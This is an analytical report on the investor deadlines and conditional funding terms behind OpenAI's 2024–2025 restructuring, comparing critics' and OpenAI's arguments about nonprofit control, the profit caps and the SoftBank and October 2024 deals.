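# The investor deadlines behind OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2026

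## OpenAI's structure and the terms of the two funding deals

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it in 2015 with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since 2019 it has done business through a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it began converting that company into one whose investors could hold ordinary shares. It completed the change on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed it.

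During that effort OpenAI raised money twice on terms that depended on the result. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could recover their money if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, and to pay less if OpenAI missed a deadline around the end of the year. Critics argued that these terms put pressure on OpenAI's board and two public officials to weaken a charity's control over a powerful technology. OpenAI argued that it could no longer raise the money its mission required under the old structure. Much of the dispute depends on the terms of the two deals, but OpenAI published neither contract.

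### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a charity, so it had no shares to sell. OpenAI (2024) put its early cash donations at $137 million, and by 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In March 2019 it therefore created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI Global, LLC later replaced. OpenAI (2019) described OpenAI LP as a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a for-profit and a nonprofit.

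The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organization's principles, came before their financial stake. OpenAI printed this term in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company at one time. Where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote, including on whether to pay investors anything.

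These promises were binding. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he said that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, that legal commitments capped profits, and that OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. In a later letter, the signatories wrote that the mission's priority came from a contract, the LLC's operating agreement.

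The profit cap limited what each investor and employee could earn, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, set it at 100 times the investment for the first round, and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Lawyers and financiers use the term "economic waterfall" for rules like these, which set the order in which a company's investors and owners receive its profits and the limits on what they receive.

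The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures invested in the first round. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, told Fortune (2026) that it put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Under a 100-fold cap, the firm could keep up to $5 billion in returns, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If the firm's stake had earned $7 billion, for example, the nonprofit would have received $2 billion.

A cap that high looked almost theoretical in 2019, but no longer did by late 2024. An investment of $50 million at a $1 billion valuation buys about 5% of a company, and a 5% stake is worth $5 billion once the company is worth $100 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. This is only a rough guide, because later rounds must have diluted Khosla's percentage, and because the cap applied to profits paid out, of which OpenAI had none. It lost $8.78 billion from operations in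 2024, according to audited accounts described by Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

The 100-fold cap applied only to the first backers. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion later in 2019, was not among them, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. The caps may also have been loosening before anyone proposed to abolish them. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, relays 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change at the time of the post.

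### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published its first plan for replacing this structure. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI's mission would be the stated benefit. The 2019 agreements, by contrast, had put the mission above investors' interests. OpenAI gave this as a reason for the change, writing that under the existing structure its directors could not directly weigh what mattered to the mission's financial backers.

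The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, reported that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise described the initial proposal as removing the nonprofit from oversight of the for-profit's activities.

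The plan therefore changed both control of OpenAI and the waterfall (the rules for dividing its profits), though either could change without the other. A recapitalization here means exchanging the old profit rights for ordinary shares. Investors give up their capped claims, and the nonprofit gives up its claim to everything above the caps.

Whether the nonprofit gains or loses from such an exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports in late 2024 of a stake worth around $37.5 billion, which would have been about 24% of a company valued at $157 billion. A 24% shareholder gets roughly 24 cents of each dollar paid out, starting with the first. Under the old waterfall, the nonprofit might have got nothing for years, then every dollar once investors had reached their caps. The nonprofit would therefore do better with shares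 unless OpenAI became enormously successful. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

Control was harder to value. Beaty (2024) reported in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* that nonprofit tax experts were asking what giving up control of the subsidiaries was worth, on top of patents, products and licenses. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, told Beaty that any restructuring would give the nonprofit full value for its stake.

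OpenAI later separated the two changes. In May 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC as well as own a large part of it (OpenAI, 2025). Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI still planned to recapitalize by swapping investors' profit-sharing units for stock and removing the caps.

### The October 2024 clause

OpenAI had promised investors a restructuring before it published any plan for one. In the October 2024 round it raised $6.6 billion at the $157 billion valuation, and the money came with a two-year limit. Journalists agree on the amount and on the two years. They disagree about the remedy:

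- Some investors could renegotiate or take back their funds if OpenAI had not completed specific changes, according to a source cited in ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*.
- Investors could withdraw their funding if the conversion failed. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached* took this from the Wall Street Journal.
- The investment would turn into debt. The newsletter The Peak attributed this to documents that the New York Times had seen.
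- OpenAI would return the money. PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* relayed this from a Wall Street Journal report of March 2025.

The New York Times version is the best supported because it relies on documents, while the others rely on people's descriptions. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. Transformer reported that OpenAI would have to repay the $6.6 billion with 9% interest. A right to get back a fixed sum plus interest is very like a loan, so one reporter could fairly call it repayment and another could call it debt. At 9%, the interest over two years comes to about $1.2 billion, for a total of roughly $7.8 billion.

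Investors most likely had a right to their money back with interest, but it is unclear whether they could collect it immediately. If they could, OpenAI would have had to find several billion dollars quickly. If their shares instead became a loan with years to run, OpenAI would have taken on new debt but kept the use of the money.

The exact deadline is also unclear. Two years from October 2024 is October 2026, but none of these accounts gives a day or states whether the two years began when investors signed or when they paid. The 9% figure is weakly supported, since Transformer is the only one of these outlets to report it. The reports also don't establish whether all investors had the right or only some, whether the interest compounded, or how the contract defined the restructuring that would satisfy it. The missing definition matters most for the argument over nonprofit control.

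### The SoftBank condition

The second deal is much better documented because SoftBank announced the main terms itself. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), dated April 1 in Japan, covers an agreement signed on March 31 in the United States with OpenAI Global and its affiliates. SoftBank would invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. Adding the full $40 billion gives the $300 billion valuation that newspapers reported.

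SoftBank was to pay in two parts. The first closing, in April 2025, was for $10 billion and did not depend on restructuring. The second, planned for December 2025, had two possible sizes:

- up to $30 billion if OpenAI Global met what SoftBank called the "Funding Conditions";
- $10 billion if it did not.

SoftBank defined the Funding Conditions as the completion of "a recapitalization of its [OpenAI Global's] economic waterfall". The deadline was the end of 2025 "or in certain circumstances, early 2026", but SoftBank did not specify the circumstances or a date in 2026. Most press reports left out the possible extension and gave the deadline as December 31. Even with the extension, the deadline was much tighter than the previous round's two-year limit, which OpenAI had been working to until then (Singh, *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion*, Reuters).

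At the first closing, SoftBank bought "Convertible Interest Rights", claims on OpenAI Global that would convert into preferred shares of a new entity once OpenAI met the Funding Conditions. Those shares carried a 1x liquidation preference, which normally means that in a sale or winding-up, the holder gets back the amount invested before common shareholders receive anything. If OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, the preferred shares would become common stock.

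SoftBank did not say in the announcement what would happen to the rights if the conversion never took place, nor did it mention a refund of the first $10 billion. In *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*, a CNBC story carried by NBC Philadelphia, a source called the instruments convertible notes, the usual name for loans that turn into shares. That would suggest an unconverted investment stayed a debt, though the source may have been using the term loosely.

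Zitron reported that OpenAI lost $41.55 billion in 2025 from changes in the fair value of instruments of this type, specifically convertible interests and a warrant liability. Accountants can treat such claims as something the company owes, and the amount owed rises with the company's value, so the company can record a loss like this without paying out any cash.

According to the announcement, SoftBank planned to syndicate up to $10 billion of the deal, meaning it would pass that part to co-investors. If OpenAI met the condition, the co-investors' money would replace some of SoftBank's, reducing SoftBank's own contribution from $40 billion to as little as $30 billion. If OpenAI failed to meet it, $10 billion from co-investors at the second closing would be added to the $10 billion SoftBank owed instead of reducing it.

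| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| First closing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second closing | up to $30 billion | $10 billion from SoftBank, plus up to $10 billion from co-investors |
| SoftBank's own total | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Whole round | $40 billion | $20 billion without co-investors, up to $30 billion with them |

The syndication rule explains the conflicting headlines. Singh's source told Reuters that SoftBank could cut the round to $20 billion, and the Wall Street Journal also reported a possible cut of $20 billion. CNBC's source said the round would shrink only to $30 billion, with SoftBank paying $20 billion and the others still paying $10 billion. SoftBank had committed to pay $20 billion whatever happened, but the round would reach $30 billion only if all the co-investors still invested in a company that had just missed its deadline. SoftBank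 was only beginning discussions with them when it made the announcement, so $20 billion is the safer figure for what OpenAI could count on.

There is also a smaller discrepancy in what SoftBank would have paid if the restructuring had failed. *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) gave Bloomberg's split of the two payments, with SoftBank paying $7.5 billion and then $22.5 billion, and the syndicate paying $2.5 billion and then $7.5 billion. On that split, SoftBank's reduced total would have been $17.5 billion, made up of the first $7.5 billion and a further $10 billion. Ghaffary's source put it at $20 billion, probably because the source counted the whole first closing as SoftBank's, including the part it passed on to the syndicate. Bloomberg's split seems sound, because SoftBank approved the same $22.5 billion in October 2025, according to *Newly completed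 OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### How much money depended on restructuring

OpenAI risked having to return the $6.6 billion it already had and losing SoftBank money it had not yet received. Adding the two amounts gives a fair idea of the stakes, but the total depends on how one counts the SoftBank deal.

If OpenAI had failed to restructure and no co-investors had then come in, the SoftBank round would have fallen by $20 billion, putting $26.6 billion at risk across both deals. If all the co-investors had come in, the round would have fallen by $10 billion, putting $16.6 billion at risk. Between 36% and 57% of the two rounds' combined $46.6 billion therefore depended on restructuring, before any interest. According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from operations in 2025, and even the smaller sum would have covered most of that loss.

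In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal put the amount at about $19 billion, which matches neither total. PYMNTS's *Pressure Grows on OpenAI as Restructuring Deadline Nears* (2025) relayed the Journal's account that investors had made this money conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025 and giving them traditional equity. If OpenAI didn't meet these conditions, some of the money would convert to debt and OpenAI could lose some of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* described the $19 billion as a single funding deal, and neither outlet broke the figure down.

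One calculation comes close to the $19 billion figure. On Bloomberg's split, SoftBank's own second payment would have dropped from $22.5 billion to $10 billion, and adding that $12.5 billion loss to the $6.6 billion from October 2024 gives $19.1 billion. The consequences would fit too, since the older money would have turned into debt and the SoftBank money would never have arrived. But PYMNTS tied the whole $19 billion to the end of 2025, while the October 2024 investors could not claim anything until October 2026. Perhaps someone confused the two deadlines as the story passed from the Journal's sources to the outlets that repeated it. The match could also be a coincidence, since there are so many figures to add and subtract, and the published terms are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

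## What critics argued and how OpenAI answered

Critics and OpenAI agreed that billions of dollars depended on the restructuring, but disagreed about who was responsible for that dependence and whether a charity could justify it.

### The critics' case

The April 2025 letter Not for Private Gain sets out the criticism most fully. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts.

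The signatories contrasted OpenAI's nonprofit with an ordinary company, whose directors can favor investors because the company exists largely for investors' benefit. Under its articles of incorporation, the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not for "the private gain of any person". The signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case about a charitable foundation. They read the decision to mean that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose and no power to take a step that clearly threatens that purpose, even if directors with no personal stake approve.

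If that is right, no funding contract could oblige the board to restructure against the mission, though one could make refusing expensive. Before October 2024, a board that kept the old structure would have had to continue raising money under it. After the October round, keeping it would also have let investors reclaim $6.6 billion, and from March 2025 it would have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion of the SoftBank round. OpenAI accepted both sets of terms before either attorney general had finished reviewing a plan.

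The signatories urged the attorneys general to ask what role investor pressure had played and whether the board had formally approved "a funding round that included investments conditioned on the restructuring". If it had, they wanted to know what information the directors had received. They did not claim to know who had agreed to those conditions.

The signatories also thought investor pressure was a particularly bad reason for this charity to change, because OpenAI had foreseen it. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019, it wrote that it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves", which the signatories compared to a sailor having himself tied to the mast. When asked that year why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, Brockman said it needed to write its own rules, including a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the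 nonprofit. Altman said in 2021 that the incentive for unlimited profit had made OpenAI "very nervous".

In a footnote, the signatories accepted that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly. But OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from its charitable status. They wrote that it should not be allowed to discard its structure in response to pressure from investors, which was "the very sort of pressure it was implemented to address".

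This part of the case doesn't depend on bad faith, since even directors who sincerely believed in the restructuring would have found it harder to change their minds once OpenAI stood to lose the money. However, the signatories had no inside account of how the directors reasoned, so they could show that the pressure existed but not that it had changed a decision.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI described the funding terms to a federal court on April 9, 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Not for Private Gain quotes passages in which OpenAI told the court that investors were less familiar with its profit interests than with its competitors' shares. OpenAI said investors in its most recent rounds had "insisted on conditions" that would release them from some funding commitments or allow "redemption of invested funds with interest"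 if the company failed to simplify its capital structure.

The release from commitments is consistent with the SoftBank condition, and the redemption is consistent with the October 2024 clause. The filing therefore supports press accounts of a right to repayment with interest, although the quoted passages do not include the interest rate or the date.

OpenAI's lawyers made a longer argument five weeks later in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated May 15 and addressed to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It answered a separate petition from a group of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, so it did not address whether the board had approved the conditional funding.

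The lawyers wrote that the existing structure did not offer employees or investors "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Many potential investors in the recent rounds had declined for that reason. Those who invested had made their money conditional on near-term structural changes.

They then explained why OpenAI needed so much money. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1, released in 2018. Competitors could pay for growth on that scale. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. The full $40 billion SoftBank round was smaller than what either Meta or Google planned to spend in a year.

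OpenAI's main conclusion from this was that if it could not compete with better-funded companies, AGI might end up in the hands of a few people and businesses with no charitable mission. A nonprofit could keep all its safeguards and still have no influence, because someone else would have built the technology they were for. OpenAI had created the capped-profit company for the same reason, and the critics accepted that change, so they could hardly object to every restructuring that investors made necessary.

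On this view, the critics had reversed cause and effect. Investors disliked the structure before they signed anything, and rejecting their conditions would have left OpenAI with the same structure and less money.

Both documents are advocacy, written by lawyers for a company that wanted to restructure. In the letter, OpenAI did not name any investor who had declined, or say how many had or how much they might have invested. Still, a company takes a serious risk if it misleads a court or a regulator. SoftBank confirmed in its announcement that conditions existed, but OpenAI's account of why other investors stayed away has no such support.

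### Whether OpenAI had a choice

Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than OpenAI wanted to take. That report and the claim that many investors declined could both be true. For example, if OpenAI had approached 40 investors for $6.6 billion, and 25 had refused because of the structure while the other 15 offered $10 billion in total, the round would still have been oversubscribed.

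At least some of the investors who wanted to take part would have been able to get their money back if the restructuring failed. Strong demand on those terms is poor evidence that they would have bought the same stake without that protection.

The Bloomberg report casts some doubt on whether OpenAI had so little choice. A company with more offers than it needs can usually bargain. OpenAI could perhaps have favored investors who asked for less protection, or raised less money without conditions. It did not tell Bonta whether it had tried either option.

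OpenAI could also have lowered the price. At a valuation of $157 billion, $6.6 billion buys about 4.2% of a company, and at half that valuation it buys 8.4%. Some investors might have accepted the old structure in return for a larger share, at the expense of existing investors and employees. But this would have helped only up to a point, because the profit cap was a multiple of the sum invested, so a lower price would have made investors more likely to reach the cap without raising it.

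Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who signed *Not for Private Gain*, argued in a separate statement that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really constrain OpenAI's ability to raise money. Someone who invested at a $157 billion valuation would reach that cap only if the company were worth at least $15.7 trillion. But the 100-fold cap covered only the first backers. A threefold cap, for example, could have started to matter at about $471 billion, or somewhat more after allowing for new shares. By May 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The strength of Zingales's objection therefore depends on the caps that the October 2024 investors had accepted, which neither side stated.

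OpenAI's use of the conditions as evidence also has a weakness. According to its letter to Bonta, the board had been considering a reorganization for about a year by May 2025, so it began several months before the October round. Investors who expected ordinary shares would want protection in case the shares never came. Some might have invested anyway if OpenAI had told them firmly that the structure would stay. The conditions show that investors wanted the restructuring and had enough bargaining power to demand protection in case it failed, but they don't show that no one would have invested without it.

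Investors' reluctance was probably real, and the board could not end it by a vote. But OpenAI tightened the constraint by agreeing to deadlines and a right to a refund, neither of which would have existed without its consent.

How much tighter they made it depends on what they are compared with. If OpenAI took the $6.6 billion in October and then failed to restructure, it would have the use of the money for about two years before owing it back with interest, whereas refusing would have left it without the money from the start. The SoftBank deal compared more favorably still with having no deal, because SoftBank had promised $20 billion whether or not the restructuring went ahead. On paper, the interest was the main thing OpenAI stood to lose by signing.

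OpenAI could not simply have returned the $6.6 billion from reserves, because it was spending the money. It lost more from operations in 2024 and 2025 than the two deals would have brought in without a restructuring. To repay investors, it would have had to find new ones just after failing to make the change that the old ones wanted. The critics' argument is strongest on this point, because a board may be free to refuse a condition when it first sees the contract but much less free two years later, after the company has hired people and ordered computing power on the assumption that it will comply.

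### What is known of the board's deliberations

OpenAI's letter to Bonta contains the main public account of what the directors considered when the company took the money, but the account is short. OpenAI wrote that the board had been considering "whether and how" to reorganize the company, and that it decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control after serious deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and discussions with both attorneys general.

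OpenAI also defended the board's quality, citing eight independent directors, among them former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, retired general Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety. After the board dismissed and soon reinstated Altman in November 2023, OpenAI had added independent directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created a Mission & Strategy Committee.

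The dates partly support both sides. The board was already thinking about a reorganization before the October 2024 round, so the investors' clause can't have started the process. But if the directors were still considering whether to reorganize, OpenAI accepted money that depended on their decision before they had made it. In May 2025, the directors changed an important part of the plan while both deadlines were running, which counts against the strongest form of the criticism.

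OpenAI did not tell Bonta which alternatives the board had studied, whether directors had voted on the funding terms, or whether the board had applied its 2019 rule excluding directors with a financial stake from such votes. Not for Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to examine the directors' interests and, if necessary, to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision. It also asked that the board have its own staff and budget, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards.

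Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* reported him as saying that restructuring was a condition of investments by SoftBank and by Thrive Capital, the venture capital firm that led the October 2024 round. This would be the most direct statement about this from anyone on the board, but it is thinly sourced. JBizNews, a small outlet, paraphrased Taylor without quoting him. In the same sentence, it wrote that the nonprofit "still owns" the for-profit company, although Microsoft alone had a stake of about $135 billion after the restructuring.

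Other coverage of Taylor's testimony does not confirm the remark. Wang reported that Taylor had testified, and Hairsine, writing for the German broadcaster DW, reported his surprise at a takeover offer from a group led by Musk's company xAI. The statement about Thrive is best treated as unconfirmed until a transcript or a fuller report supports it. The part about SoftBank adds little, since SoftBank had already announced its condition.

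Even an exact quotation would leave the critics' question open, because Taylor could confirm that the investors had set a condition without saying whether the directors had approved it in advance or what consequences they had expected from refusing later. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the question either.

### Competition and the charity's purpose

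Even if OpenAI was right about the money and could not keep up with its competitors under the old structure, it would still have to show that keeping up served the charity's purpose. Building AGI is only a means to that purpose.

OpenAI's argument for connecting fundraising to its mission is in its Charter, which it adopted before it had any investors. The Charter states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If that is correct, raising money for computing power also serves the mission.

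Not for Private Gain pointed to other parts of the same document, where OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Brockman had said in 2019 that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. A charity with these commitments can't assume that whatever helps it win the race also helps its beneficiaries.

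The signatories concluded that the competitive argument works only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its rivals, and they doubted this. They cited reports that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing, failed to give its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and privately lobbied against regulation it supported in public. The nonprofit's duty to humanity, they wrote, was what most distinguished OpenAI from its competitors, and under the December 2024 plan that duty would no longer govern the business.

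An obvious objection to the list of failures is that the nonprofit's control can't have been worth much if OpenAI did all this under it. The signatories anticipated this and answered that the old structure at least gave the attorneys general a commitment they could enforce, so the remedy was to enforce it. That is a fair legal answer, but it depends on officials being willing and able to supervise a fast-moving technology company.

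The signatories also expected OpenAI to argue that an American company must build AGI before a Chinese one, as it had suggested in a submission to the White House's science and technology office. They replied that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier, and that if the goal was for the United States to get there first, a charity could offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer or to the government.

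This reply sets a high standard for OpenAI. The Charter's promise to help a rival applies only if the rival is committed to safety and close to success, and OpenAI's directors could reasonably have judged that no such rival existed. In that case, competing and raising the money to do so would have been consistent with the Charter. The signatories asked whether this was OpenAI's position and what justified it. In the letter to Bonta, OpenAI came close to answering when it stressed that its for-profit competitors had no charitable mission and defended its own safety record, but it did not compare their safety work with its own.

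The two sides were closer on principle than their language suggests. The signatories accepted that competitive advantage might be relevant, and OpenAI accepted that the mission came first. They disagreed about how much of its old structure OpenAI could give up for funding before it became just another well-funded competitor. By the time OpenAI wrote to Bonta, it could say that the nonprofit would keep control. This made its argument about competitors without a charitable mission much stronger than it had been in December 2024, provided the nonprofit still had enough control to put the mission ahead of investors.

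## Whether investors required an end to nonprofit control

OpenAI's old structure capped investors' profits and gave a nonprofit control over decisions. OpenAI could have removed the caps and given every investor ordinary shares while a charity still chose the whole board, or kept the caps and let investors choose the board.

Accounts of the funding deadlines often treated restructuring and ending nonprofit control as the same requirement. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that investors could reportedly claw back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't "shed its nonprofit controls" in time. But SoftBank's published condition required only a recapitalization of the economic waterfall. SoftBank Group expected its rights to convert into shares of "a new entity" and did not specify who would choose that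 entity's directors. Under this wording, OpenAI could meet the condition with the nonprofit still in charge, although SoftBank published only a summary, not the contract.

In an April 2025 letter to the attorneys general, critics objected that OpenAI had never explained why simpler finances required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI had complained that investors found its profit interests unfamiliar, but ordinary shares would solve that problem without a change in control.

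Investors could still have reasons to care about both the profit caps and nonprofit control. Suppose a fund invests $100 million under a threefold cap, so it can collect at most $300 million, and its share of the profits would be $500 million without the cap. A decision that reduces that share to $400 million costs the fund nothing. If the fund holds ordinary shares, the same decision costs it $100 million. Removing the caps therefore gives investors more reason to worry about who runs the company.

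### The test in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business but still planned to turn the business into a PBC and remove the caps on investors' profits. This makes the May decision the best available test of what investors needed. In a letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but did not suit a world with many AGI companies. He said OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

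If investors had needed an end to nonprofit control, this announcement should have started a dispute over their money. Lovely asked that day whether OpenAI now owed investors $26.6 billion plus interest. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Two days later, The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) cited a report in The Information that, according to Altman, SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion.

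Altman had an interest in sounding confident, so SoftBank's own response is better evidence. On May 13, its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said "nothing has really changed" while taking questions about the company's annual results. A CNBC story carried by NBC DFW described the remark as SoftBank's first public approval of the plan.

In the transcript, SoftBank's *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, a reporter from the Yomiuri newspaper asked whether SoftBank's investment would suffer now that OpenAI had given up on becoming a for-profit organization. Goto replied that the press had misunderstood. He said the nonprofit was at the top, the company that did the business was underneath, and OpenAI had only announced a direction, so nothing had changed "at this moment". His point was partly about timing. He did not compare the new plan with the December 2024 plan and conclude that they were the same.

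Goto also said that he did not consider the direction wrong, that SoftBank had expected it, and that SoftBank had invested in the business vehicle, which he hoped would grow. When another reporter asked whether the event that would reduce the commitment to $20 billion was happening, he said no. He described the condition as the completion of OpenAI's reorganization and did not mention removing the nonprofit.

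Goto's claim that SoftBank had expected the change is plausible. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. SoftBank signed its agreement six weeks later, so it may have committed its money knowing that the nonprofit might stay in control. But he could have meant only that SoftBank expected a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

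Goto spoke only for SoftBank. NBC DFW cited reports from Bloomberg and the Financial Times that Microsoft had not yet approved the restructuring. Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their partnership at the time, so the delay is weak evidence that Microsoft objected to nonprofit control.

The clearest evidence is that SoftBank made its second payment while the nonprofit still appointed the PBC's board. SoftBank announced in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) that it had made the payment on December 26, after OpenAI had completed the recapitalization. Either the contract did not require an end to nonprofit control, or SoftBank chose not to enforce that requirement.

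### Why investors accepted the new plan

The simplest explanation is that investors wanted ordinary shares and were willing to accept a charity choosing the board. This fits SoftBank's published condition, OpenAI's description of investors' complaints, and Goto's answers.

Lovely argued in Obsolete that investors were probably more at ease because the nonprofit's control had become weaker. The nonprofit would change from an active manager into a shareholder that could hire and fire directors, an arrangement investors knew well. He called their apparent calm "the biggest tell" that the May plan did not differ much from the original one.

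Not For Private Gain (2025) set out the legal basis for this view in a follow-up letter to the attorneys general on May 12. Its five signatories, who included the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, compared the nonprofit's existing powers with those it would have by default under Delaware law, without speculating about investors' motives.

Under the old company's operating agreement, the mission came before profit. The nonprofit also owned the entity that managed the company, so the nonprofit's board could make business decisions itself. A PBC's directors only have to balance the mission against other interests, including shareholders'. A controlling shareholder normally elects the directors, may be able to remove them, and votes on major transactions, but does not run the business.

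Suppose OpenAI could give public laboratories free use of a model for medical research, but doing so would reduce its profit by $1 billion. Suppose also that its directors believe this would advance the mission.

In the old company, the loss to investors would not have been enough reason to refuse the gift. If the managers had resisted, the nonprofit's board could have made the decision itself. In a PBC, the directors would have to weigh the $1 billion against the public benefit, and they could lawfully approve or refuse the gift. The nonprofit could then dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. Not For Private Gain made this last point in a footnote, and it is the best answer to the claim that the power to fire directors preserves everything that matters.

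The difference may be smaller in practice. A duty to balance leaves directors plenty of room to favor the mission, and the nonprofit would presumably choose people who wanted to. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business* reported that the two boards would probably have the same members at first. But those directors would owe different duties on each board. When they disagreed about a costly decision, a director who sided with shareholders could make a legal argument that the old operating agreement had ruled out.

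Lovely was therefore right that the change in duties favored investors. It is harder to show that they accepted the plan for this reason, because investors who had never minded nonprofit control would have reacted just as calmly. Only an offer of ordinary shares in a company that still put its mission first could have shown which explanation was correct. The signatories proposed such an arrangement, asking for a certificate of incorporation (the company's founding legal document) that made the mission the directors' primary duty. They wrote that OpenAI could simplify its capital structure this way.

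Under the final terms of OpenAI's restructuring, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this rule but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, apart from its powers over safety decisions and the choice of directors.

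SoftBank paid in full under these terms, so it was evidently willing to accept a company that put its mission first in one important area. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether it would have accepted the same rule for every decision. The evidence is consistent with investors insisting on ordinary shares but not on removing the nonprofit, though they may have cared a good deal about how much the nonprofit could do.

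### What the nonprofit received in exchange for the caps

The caps ended on October 28, 2025, and the nonprofit received shares in their place. The board's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that these shares were "currently valued at approximately $130 billion". OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the nonprofit's stake as 26% of the company, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

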